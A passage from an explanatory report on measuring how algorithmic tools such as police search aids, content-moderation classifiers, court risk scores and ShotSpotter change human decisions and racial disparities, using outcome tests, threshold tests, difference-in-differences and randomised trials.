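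| Threshold (falls to 15%) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 232 | 23.5% |
| Pool (twice as many similar drivers) | 2,000 | 13.4% | 268 | 28.0% |
| Information and threshold | 1,000 | 23.9% | 239 | 28.1% |

Doubling the pool doubles the searches without changing either rate, so neither a decision-rate test nor an outcome test would detect the change. The evaluator would have to count searches per resident, or at least stops. An outcome test would also miss the combination in the last row, where better information raises the success rate and a lower threshold reduces it. The success rate therefore barely moves, while searches rise by 78%.

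If the risk distribution stays fixed, lowering the threshold raises the search rate and lowers the success rate, and raising it does the reverse. So if both rates rise or both fall, the risk distribution must have changed. If they move in opposite directions, the cause could be a change in the threshold, the information or the pool.

A threshold test can separate changes in risk from changes in the threshold if its assumptions about risk are right. It works best for explaining a deployment effect that the evaluator has already estimated from decision rates. Even then, the explanation can depend on which change is calculated first. In the last row, the search rate rises by 10.5 points. The lower threshold accounts for nearly 10 of those points if it is applied first, but only about 7 if the better information is applied first.

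*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm for child-protection workers, includes a model of how the algorithm could change decisions by improving workers' information. In the model, workers see a noisy signal of each child's risk and use it to decide whether to investigate. The algorithm makes the signal less noisy, perhaps because workers spend less time looking for data and more time thinking. This reduces harm to children in the model, especially in groups whose members vary more in risk. So even a tool that reduces noise equally for everyone can change decisions more for one group than for another.

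### A tool that informs officers about one group

In a hypothetical town, officers stop 100 local drivers and 100 visiting drivers. In each group, 30 drivers look suspicious and each have a 30% chance of carrying contraband. The other 70 carry no contraband. Officers search anyone whose risk is at least 20%, so they search all 30 suspicious drivers in each group.

The force then buys a tool that draws on local records. It divides the 30 suspicious local drivers into 10 with a 70% risk and 20 with a 10% risk, but provides no new information about visitors. Officers keep the 20% threshold for everyone.

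| Per 100 drivers | Searches | Searches that find contraband | Success rate | Innocent drivers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, before | 30 | 9 | 30% | 21 |
| Local drivers, after | 10 | 7 | 70% | 3 |
| Visiting drivers, after | 30 | 9 | 30% | 21 |

Officers now search visitors three times as often as local drivers, and searches of visitors succeed less than half as often. The outcome test therefore wrongly indicates a lower threshold for visitors, as does the robust outcome test, which requires both rates to support the same conclusion. Measuring the change in search rates gives the right answer, assuming nothing else changed. The rate fell by 20 percentage points for local drivers and stayed the same for visitors.

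The robust test fails because it assumes that visitors' share of drivers only rises or only falls as risk increases, which is no longer true. Before the tool, visitors made up half of the drivers at both levels of risk, which is consistent with the assumption. Afterwards, they made up 50% of drivers with no risk, 0% at a risk of 10%, 100% at 30% and 0% at 70%.

Any tool that is much more accurate for one group can cause this problem. Accurate information pushes risk estimates towards the low and high ends, so the group that officers can now judge well makes up most of the people at both extremes, and the other group makes up most of those in between. Gaebler and Goel show that the assumption holds when both groups' risks follow beta distributions with the same variance, which roughly means that the groups are equally hard to judge. A face-matching or fraud model trained mostly on one group's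 records could easily leave the other group harder to judge.

With loans, the robust test can wrongly indicate discrimination against the group that is easier to judge, whereas with searches it can do so against the group that is harder to judge. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of a second group, which is easier to judge, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group.

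The threshold test allows for officers judging one group more easily than another, but if only some departments have the tool, the evaluator would have to fit the model separately to adopters and non-adopters, before and after adoption. Even then, the evaluator can't infer the officers' threshold from the counts for local drivers, because any threshold above 10% and up to 70% gives the same 10 searches.

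Visitors could still reasonably complain about the tool. Before deployment, officers searched 23% of both innocent visitors and innocent local drivers. Deployment reduced the rate to 3% for innocent local drivers but left it at 23% for innocent visitors.

### Police searches after marijuana legalisation

The closest precedent in policing is a study of a change in the law. Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, expanded their 2017 research to about 95 million stops. Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana in December 2012, and the researchers compared searches by the state patrols there with searches in 12 states where it remained illegal. They left out searches that officers carry out as a matter of procedure, such as those after an arrest.

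Their difference-in-differences model was

log-odds of a search = state + race + b × time + effect of legalisation for drivers of that race

The last term applies only to stops in Colorado and Washington after legalisation. Its estimates were −0.96 for white drivers, −0.98 for Black drivers and −0.69 for Hispanic drivers, so legalisation reduced the odds of a search by about 62% for white and Black drivers and 50% for Hispanic drivers. In the year after legalisation, officers in the two states searched about a third fewer drivers who had no contraband.

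The gaps in search rates between groups shrank in percentage points, but officers were still more likely to search Black and Hispanic drivers than white drivers. The estimates imply that Hispanic drivers' odds of being searched, relative to white drivers', rose by about 31%. A policy can therefore reduce searches of every group and still leave one group relatively worse off.

Pierson and colleagues also ran the threshold test on stops in Colorado and Washington before and after legalisation. Black and Hispanic drivers faced lower thresholds than white drivers in both periods. Thresholds fell for every group after legalisation, although some of these decreases were not statistically significant.

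Lower thresholds alone would have led to more searches, but officers searched far fewer drivers. If the threshold estimates are right, the drop must have come from a change in drivers' risk, probably because a driver with a small amount of marijuana was no longer carrying contraband. An evaluator who had only the thresholds would have wrongly concluded that searches increased.

Pierson and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower thresholds. Officers may have continued to search people who would have been risky under the old law, turned their attention to more serious crimes such as trafficking, or had more time for searches that were less likely to succeed. The thresholds before and after the change in law are also hard to compare, because a 40% chance of finding contraband meant something different once the law had changed what counted as contraband.

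The evidence for an effect is stronger for search rates than for thresholds. Search rates showed no sharp drop in the 12 comparison states at the end of 2012, but the researchers did not compare thresholds before and after that date in those states, so the fall in thresholds has no comparison group. The standard errors of 0.02 to 0.06 understate the uncertainty in the search estimates, because only two states changed the law. Fourteen states make 91 possible pairs, so a permutation test comparing Colorado and Washington with every other pair could not give a p-value below about 1%. Colorado also passed a law in May 2013 limiting the amount of marijuana's active ingredient in drivers' blood, which may have affected searches.

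An evaluator could use the same design for an AI system with a clear start date, estimating a separate effect for each racial group. The evaluator should also estimate thresholds at the comparison sites to check whether they were falling everywhere. A tool that predicts contraband would not normally change what counts as contraband, so its effect on thresholds would be easier to interpret than a law's, though its start date might be harder to define.

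### When a change in thresholds is an effect of deployment

An evaluator can attribute a change in thresholds to the system if several conditions hold.

1. Thresholds at adopting and other sites would have changed by the same amount without the system. Similar trends in search rates don't establish this, because search rates also depend on risk. The evaluator needs threshold estimates from several earlier periods.
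2. Success means the same thing throughout. If police begin to count smaller finds when they adopt the system, thresholds will appear to rise.
3. The system does not change who enters the pool in a way that the model mistakes for a new threshold. If it also guides stops, the evaluator should study the decision to stop as well.
4. The model allows the system to change each group's risk distribution. Otherwise, better information about one group can look like a change in that group's threshold.
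5. Officials still act on something close to a single threshold for each group.
6. The estimates are precise enough to detect a change that matters.

Imprecise threshold estimates are a serious obstacle. In the North Carolina study by Simoiu and colleagues, the estimated threshold for Black drivers was 7%, with an interval from 3% to 10%, or about 3.5 points either way. Difference-in-differences combines four such estimates. If each had an independent error of that size, the interval for the effect would extend 7 points either way, which is as large as the threshold itself. For white drivers, whose threshold had an interval of 1 point either way, the interval for the effect would extend 2 points.

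Some of the errors may cancel, because the same wrong assumption could affect every period. But each estimate would use only part of the data, which tends to widen its interval. Stronger assumptions can narrow the intervals. In the 2020 study, the interval for the gap between Black and white thresholds in six cities was only about 1 point either way, although the number of searches was similar to North Carolina's. Part of the difference in width probably comes from the newer model's stronger assumption that places within a state or city resemble one another.

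Deployment can lower a group's threshold without making officials more willing to act, because a new score may exaggerate that group's risk.

Checking a random sample of cases can separate information from thresholds far more reliably. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this at Facebook, using the example of reviewers who decide whether posts break a rule against bullying. Experts check some of the posts, including ones the reviewers left up. The evaluator then knows φ, the share of posts that break the rule, as well as the share of acceptable posts reviewers remove and the share of bullying posts they miss.

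The method uses the same bell curves as the fast version of the threshold test. Let z(q) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share q below it. Then

signal at which reviewers act, x = z(1 − false positive rate)

ease of telling posts apart, δ = x − z(false negative rate)

threshold = 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − φ) ÷ φ × exp(δ² ÷ 2 − δx)]

Suppose 10% of posts break the rule against bullying. Before getting an AI tool, reviewers remove 10% of acceptable posts and miss 42% of bullying ones. With the tool, they remove 8% of acceptable posts and miss 28% of bullying ones. δ rises from about 1.5 to 2.0, which means the tool has given reviewers better information, but the threshold is about 20% both times, so their standard hasn't changed. We can solve for the three unknowns because we have three measurements: the share of posts that break the rule and the two error rates. Police stop records provide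 only two measurements.

The bell curves can still fit the data badly. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that are obviously bullying, obviously harmless or ambiguous, which form three peaks that two bell curves can't reproduce. A low δ can mean either that the posts are hard to judge or that the reviewers are careless. A benefits agency could use this method by investigating a random sample of claims, but police can't lawfully search a random sample of cars to get the same information.

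### Decisions made entirely by software

When software makes the decision alone, the agency knows the score that triggers action and doesn't need a threshold test to estimate it. The evaluator still has to find out what that score means for each group. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the decision threshold, such as a score of 0.8, from the implied threshold, which is the share of posts with that score that actually break the rule. The two are equal only if the score is calibrated.

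Few posts have exactly the cut-off score, so the evaluator uses posts with similar scores. A simple average of their outcomes would usually be too low, because high scores are rare and most posts near the cut-off are slightly below it. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a line through the outcomes on both sides, giving the closest scores the most weight, and take its value at the cut-off. This requires experts to check posts on both sides, including those the software left up.

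The right implied threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a bullying post is c times as harmful as removing an acceptable one, the threshold that minimises total harm is 1 ÷ (1 + c). With c = 4, the software should remove posts with at least a 20% chance of breaking the rule. If wrongly removing a post is 10 times as harmful as missing a bullying one, c is 0.1 and the threshold is about 91%. Bakalar and colleagues argue that groups should have equal implied thresholds if mistakes are equally harmful for each. Their figures are hypothetical and do not measure Facebook's systems.

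*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) tested an old version of a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about new jobs if their score was above a cut-off. A notification counted as a success if the member applied, and counted for more if a recruiter paid attention to the application. Just above the cut-off, men had better outcomes than women with similar scores. The algorithm therefore underestimated men's chances relative to women's, and men had to meet a higher standard to be notified.

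Yu and Saint-Jacques then estimated that if LinkedIn corrected the scores and sent the same number of notifications for each job, men would receive more notifications, women would receive fewer, and the total outcome would rise by almost 1%. But recruiters may have overlooked applications from women, which could explain part of the gap in outcomes. If so, correcting the scores would build the recruiters' bias into the algorithm.

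An evaluator who can't see the scores can sometimes use the order in which software ranks people to test for bias. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, reason that if a ranking is unbiased, swapping two neighbours should not improve results on average, whatever their groups. When they ranked candidates by the LinkedIn scores, men had better outcomes than the women placed just above them, which agreed with a direct check of the scores. The test can miss a small bias because neighbours may differ in quality, although these differences tend to be smaller in longer lists.

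Both LinkedIn studies describe the algorithm's standard while it was in use, but neither compares that standard with the one behind notifications sent before the algorithm existed. No published study appears to have run outcome or threshold tests at both adopting and non-adopting sites, before and after an AI deployment.

With full automation, an agency can make a more direct comparison by running the software on old cases that people decided without it. Suppose caseworkers investigated 100 of 1,000 past claims, and the software would have chosen 120, including 60 of the same ones. The software would have changed 100 decisions, adding 60 investigations and removing 40, for an average effect of 2 percentage points on the investigation rate. The evaluator can also calculate the effect for each group.

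This comparison assumes the software has the same information it would have had at the time, and that its developers did not train it on those claims. It also assumes nobody overrides the software and people don't change how or whether they claim once they know about it. It can't show whether the 60 added investigations would have found fraud, because caseworkers never investigated those claims.

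## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Courts leave the final decision to a judge, so researchers have to measure a risk score's effect by comparing decisions that judges made with and without it. Running the score on old cases isn't enough. Researchers have made this comparison for bail in Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah and for sentencing in Virginia. A related study covers immigration detention.

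Most of these tools use a simple point system. Their designers estimate how facts such as age and criminal history relate to an outcome such as rearrest, then convert the results into points (American Constitution Society, 2018). Anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off counts as high risk. Courts often attach a recommended action to each level of risk, but the judge can usually ignore it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history.

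Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and found only one real use of more advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools, which ranked a defendant who went on to commit misconduct above one who did not 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence therefore shows how judges respond to a short label from a moderately accurate checklist. None of these studies tested a system that reads the police report and writes out its reasons, which might influence judges more or in other ways.

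### Kentucky's 2011 reform

In June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail. It also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

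Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were going back to their old ways. Changes in the law may also have contributed. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* notes that these changes gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations.

A rise in release without bail can overstate how many more people leave jail, because some of those defendants would have paid bail. If 13 more defendants in every 100 are released without bail, but 9 of them would have paid it, only 4 more go free. Stevenson found that the reform increased pretrial release only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

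Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends between regions. This adjustment matters if judges in some places follow a reform more closely than judges elsewhere. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another county has 500 of each, and its judges raise the rate by 5 points for both. Across the two counties, the rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants, even though the increase within each county is the same for both groups.

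### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the reform, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The same prediction of what a defendant will do can come with many different recommendations about how the judge should respond. Kentucky's tool scored defendants from 0 to 24, with 0–5 counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. The legislature recommended lenient bail, which requires no money, for everyone scoring below 14, or 90% of cases. Judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, so a recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

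Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the tool's method of calculating risk did not change. She used difference-in-differences to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. This is close to Stevenson's figure, since a 15-point rise in 90% of cases is 13.5 points overall.

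Among other changes, House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed who came before a judge, so Albright excluded those offences. But her data begin less than three months before the reform, which leaves only a short period for checking parallel trends.

The law also required judges to discuss the risk level. Judges set bail over the phone after talking to a court officer for a few minutes, and some may never have asked for the level before. For those judges, the law would have added a prediction as well as a recommendation. The records do not cover these discussions, so Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law from the drop in lenient bail at each cut-off.

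| Drop in lenient bail at the cut-off, in points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (scores 5 and 6) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high (scores 13 and 14) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Defendants who score 5 and 6 have nearly the same risk, but judges hear "low" for a 5 and "moderate" for a 6. After the law, both scores come with the same lenient recommendation, so the 9.9-point drop between them is the effect of the label when judges hear it every time. Before the law, the drop was 7.9 points, or 80% as large. If the label affects all judges equally, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law.

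At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation changes along with the label. The drop there grew by 6.2 points, but part of that growth could come from the 20% of cases in which judges were newly hearing the label. The label's full effect at this cut-off can be no more than 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points, so

smallest effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

Judges set lenient bail in 16% of cases that scored 14. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 30–40% relative to that rate.

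The lower end of this range depends heavily on the 80% figure. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the label's effect could be as large as 13 points, and half of that would account for the whole 6.2-point change. The 2-point change behind the 80% figure was not statistically significant, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 does not include sampling error.

Better evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanours who scored 0. Judges could tell without the tool that these defendants were low risk, so they learned almost nothing from the label. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from a baseline of 66%.

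### Why a recommendation might matter on its own

Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody finds out. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it. In a simplified version of her model, the judge sets money bail when

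chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

where the chance of misconduct is the chance under lenient bail, and the chance of detention is the chance that the defendant can't pay. Suppose half of defendants can't pay, the judge counts a detention as a cost of 2, and the blame for misconduct is 5. The judge then sets money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 20%. If a lenient recommendation reduces the blame from 5 to 4, the threshold rises to 25%.

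In this model, a recommendation changes the threshold, while a prediction changes the judge's estimate of each defendant's risk. Albright's results are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey risk, since otherwise the reform should have had little effect on judges who already knew the risk level. But the results do not show that blame explains the effect. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, which wrote this recommendation into law. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

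Race was only a control variable in this study. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones. Criminal Legal News describes the finding but names Stevenson as the author, and quotes her as saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. The finding is evidence that the same label can lead to different decisions. It does not by itself show that judges used a lower threshold for Black defendants, because people with the same label can differ in their actual risk and in what the court officer told the judge.

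### Sentencing in Virginia

In the 1990s, Virginia's legislature lengthened sentences for violent crime and set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up space. From July 2002, courts across the state calculated risk scores for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies if they had no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. People with low scores had a box ticked on the front of their file to recommend an alternative punishment.

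Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off score for a recommendation of leniency. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But a difference-in-differences comparison between defendants who were eligible for scoring and those who weren't showed almost no net effect on incarceration or sentence length. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, which created a gap at the cut-off but left the overall incarceration rate about the same.

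Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell in Virginia, although sending riskier people to prison in place of safer ones should have reduced crime. A simulation by Kleinberg and co-authors had suggested that an algorithm making bail decisions on its own could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether prison had made people more likely to reoffend, which could have explained their result, but found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

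Age seems to explain much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. Relative to older defendants, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after adoption, and their sentences became 12% longer. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. Counting every such decision as a prediction error exaggerates how much better predictions could help.

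The findings on race are less clear. Statewide, the researchers found no effect on the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap grew in the courts where the low-risk label had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score. A statewide average can hide this kind of harm when many judges ignore the tool.

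Judges appeared to use the score less over time. Only about 70% of defendants who seemed eligible received one, so the small average effect partly reflects incomplete use. Prosecutors also influenced many sentences through plea agreements and could see the scores while negotiating. The study therefore measures how the tool affected the whole process, not just judges. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people.

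Virginia also introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only widen the guidelines to allow longer sentences, but sentences fell on average after its adoption. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient with someone the tool had not marked as high risk, because they could point to the score if that person reoffended. This fits Albright's explanation, but the sample was small, and the comparison left out sexual assault cases because of a change in how the guidelines worked.

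### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a risk tool to help officers decide whom to detain. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option that day. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

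ICE in effect introduced a stricter detention policy by changing the software that recommended whether to detain or release people. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but hardly any of the recommendations to detain. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers still rarely overrode those recommendations, though slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people.

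The missing recommendation may not explain the whole effect, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time and the tool began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. The study also had no comparison group, so the result holds only if nothing else changed release decisions in early June 2017. The data did not include race or nationality.

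### Trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as a null result. Across 1,891 cases, showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to how often decisions were too harsh or too lenient, for either sex or any racial group. The trial could have missed a modest effect, because a sample of this size gives a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either way for an outcome that occurs in about 30% of cases. Raji and Liu argue that showing the PSA in only half of cases may also have altered the judge's response.

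A 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and co-authors of data from the same trial found that the PSA's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh more often than decisions made without it. If that is right, judges were sensible to ignore some of the recommendations.

A newer and larger trial, in four Utah counties, gives a different result. It randomly assigned 9,855 defendants to a judge who saw the PSA or to one who did not. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial mainly to illustrate a new way of valuing the consequences of decisions, but its published counts also allow a direct comparison of the two groups. "Release" here means that the judge did not require cash bail.

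| Share of defendants released | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 18.3% | 23.6% | 5.3 |
| PSA recommended release | 20.2% | 28.1% | 7.9 |
| PSA did not recommend release | 14.7% | 15.6% | 0.9 |

The 95% interval for the overall difference is about 3.7 to 6.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the effect was on defendants for whom the PSA recommended release. Within two years, 17.1% of the defendants whose judges saw the PSA had been arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 16.2% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 2 points.

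The Utah figures also show why an agreement rate is a poor measure of influence. Judges who saw the PSA made the decision it recommended in 48% of cases, compared with 42% for judges who did not see it. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA agreed with it 70% of the time, but they may have made most of those same decisions without it.

The Utah comparison covers only each defendant's first arrest during the trial and excludes people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read. The same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so if they applied what they learned from it to cases without it, the comparison understates the PSA's effect.

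Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also report a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants would otherwise be incarcerated, the rate would fall from 50% to 39%, which is not small. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Utah trial is better evidence of a sizable effect.

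### Why the results differ

| Place | What changed | Comparison | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Lenient recommendation added, risk level made compulsory | High-risk cases | Lenient bail up 15 points |
| Virginia | Score and recommendation added | Ineligible defendants | Almost no net change in incarceration |
| ICE | Release recommendation removed, scores and referrals changed | Earlier decisions | Releases down about 5 points |
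| Dane County | PSA shown in half of cases | Random halves | No detectable change |
| Utah | PSA shown for about half of defendants | Random halves | Release up 5.3 points |

A recommendation can change overall decision rates only if it differs from what officials were already doing. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants when judges were granting it to a third. In Utah, the PSA recommended release for about 65% of defendants, while judges without it released 18%. The Dane County judge was already more lenient than the PSA in many cases, so the PSA had less room to increase release. A risk score without a recommendation doesn't inherently favor release or jail, because it ranks defendants without setting how many to jail.

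The effort needed to override a recommendation also matters. A Kentucky judge who wanted money bail for a low-risk defendant had to give a reason. In Virginia, the low-risk label only added alternative punishments to the sentences that complied with the guidelines, so a judge could impose the usual jail term without writing a justification. This may help explain why Virginia judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion.

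A default has the largest effect when no official has to act on it. In *No Money Bail, No Problems*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the effect on rearrest was small and not statistically significant. Judges could not override the programme's releases, whereas they could override House Bill 463's recommendation of release and did so more often over time.

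Officials also face different risks when they override a tool. Bail judges are independent and take most of the public blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, so a recommendation to release can protect them. ICE officers answer to supervisors who can reverse a release, and they almost always followed recommendations to detain. This is a counterexample to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on these tools, but their review covers courts and parole boards, and an agency with a strict hierarchy may be quite different.

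The length of a study also affects the result. Albright's data end two years after Kentucky's reform, while Stevenson followed the reform until more than half of the increase had disappeared. Virginia's judges seemed to lose interest in the score too. A short trial or first-year evaluation could therefore overstate the lasting effect. It could instead understate the effect if officials need time to trust a tool, though none of the courts studied so far shows that pattern.

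### Changes in thresholds that nobody measured

None of these studies estimated how a tool changed the threshold that officials applied to each racial group. Changes in decision rates are not enough to infer this, because those rates also depend on each group's risk distribution. Kentucky judges overrode more recommendations for Black defendants, which makes an unequal change in thresholds plausible but does not measure it.

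House Bill 463 applied to all of Kentucky at once, so no county in the state could serve as a comparison for how thresholds would have changed without it. High-risk cases can't serve as the comparison either, because excluding everyone below a certain score removes most of the risk distribution that a threshold test has to estimate.

The Utah trial could support a marginal outcome test. If seeing the PSA never led judges to detain someone they would otherwise have released, the formula for comparing strict and lenient judges also works for comparing judges with and without the PSA. For every 100 defendants, judges with the PSA released 5.3 more than judges without it, and police arrested or cited 0.84 more released defendants for new offences. Dividing 0.84 by 5.3 gives a rearrest rate of about 16% for people released because of the PSA, compared with 12% for those released without it. The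 16% estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 27%. The published counts do not divide these decisions by race. Separate rates for white and non-white defendants would show whether the PSA led judges to accept more risk from one group than from the other, but they would be even less precise.

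## What happened when police and public services adopted automated systems

An automated system can change decisions about people it was never meant to assess. ShotSpotter detects gunfire, but its clearest measured effect in Chicago was on emergency calls unrelated to guns.

### ShotSpotter's accuracy and the time it takes

ShotSpotter's microphones, mounted on buildings and lampposts, pick up loud bangs. Machine-learning software classifies each sound and locates its source, a reviewer at the vendor, SoundThinking, checks the recording, and police send officers to the spot. SoundThinking says the system was 97% accurate from 2019 to 2021, but nobody has tested this independently, according to *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023).

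Chicago police reported no crime after 86% of the 37,763 alerts analysed in ABC7 Chicago's *No crimes reported by Chicago police after 86% of ShotSpotter gunfire alerts*. Some of those alerts may still have been real gunfire, because a shot may leave no casing, victim or witness, and officers who find nothing can't tell whether the alert was false or the gunman had left. The 86% figure also excludes shots that the sensors missed, and Type Investigations (2024) reports that the system routinely failed to detect shootings in the area it covered.

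A more accurate system would still have used a lot of police time. Chicago received about 70 alerts a day, and each one occupied three or so officers for about 20 minutes at the scene, or roughly 75 hours of officers' time a day. If 3% of alerts were false, eliminating them would have saved only two call-outs a day.

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, affected people who called 911 about something other than gunfire. After police adopted it, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, the time from call to arrival rose by 13%, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

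Chicago installed ShotSpotter sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with the most violent. In the 2023 draft, Topper and Ferrazares applied difference-in-differences to about 3.6 million of the most urgent 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. The sample leaves out ShotSpotter alerts, so it covers only emergencies that people reported.

| Urgent 911 calls | Average | Estimated effect |
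|---|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher sends an officer | 4 min 42 s | +64 s |
| Time until an officer arrives | 12 min 51 s | +103 s |
| Share of calls that end in an arrest | 2.4% | −0.2 points |

Arrests fell by about two for every 1,000 calls. For domestic battery and domestic disturbances, they fell by 13% to 14%. Arrests after calls about guns did not clearly change, perhaps because the alerts had already brought officers close to the scene.

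### Does officers' time explain the delay?

Topper and Ferrazares found longer delays when officers were scarce or alerts were frequent, as we would expect if alerts keep officers from answering other calls. The delay in arrival was 60 seconds on days when a district had more officers than usual and 138 seconds when it had fewer. It reached nearly three minutes on the evening shift, when there were many alerts, and was close to zero between 7am and 3pm, when there were few. In districts that already had the sensors, each extra alert in a day was associated with 6 more seconds before dispatch and 8 more before arrival.

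The alerts would account for only roughly half of the estimated delays. A district with the sensors had about six alerts a day, which at those rates would add 37 seconds before dispatch and 48 before arrival. Even these figures may be too high, because days with a lot of gunfire probably bring more emergencies of other kinds too.

Six alerts also take up only about 7 of the roughly 1,300 hours that a district's officers work each day. Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, raises a similar doubt in City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026). In 2024, Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls a month but only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without an accompanying 911 call. A small demand on officers' time can cause long delays if it comes when every patrol car is busy, which fits the evening results. But Topper and Ferrazares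 calculate that a district would need 36% more officers to cancel the delay, which is a large increase to offset alerts that take up about half a percent of officers' hours.

Another programme may have contributed to the delays. Chicago police were also opening Strategic Decision Support Centers, where staff monitor cameras and use software that predicts where crime will occur. All 12 districts with ShotSpotter got a centre, on average 73 days before the sensors, though in one district the gap was only three days. Controlling for the centres raised the estimated delays slightly, to 75 and 121 seconds, but it is hard to separate the effects of two programmes that start so close together.

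### Missing arrival times and other checks

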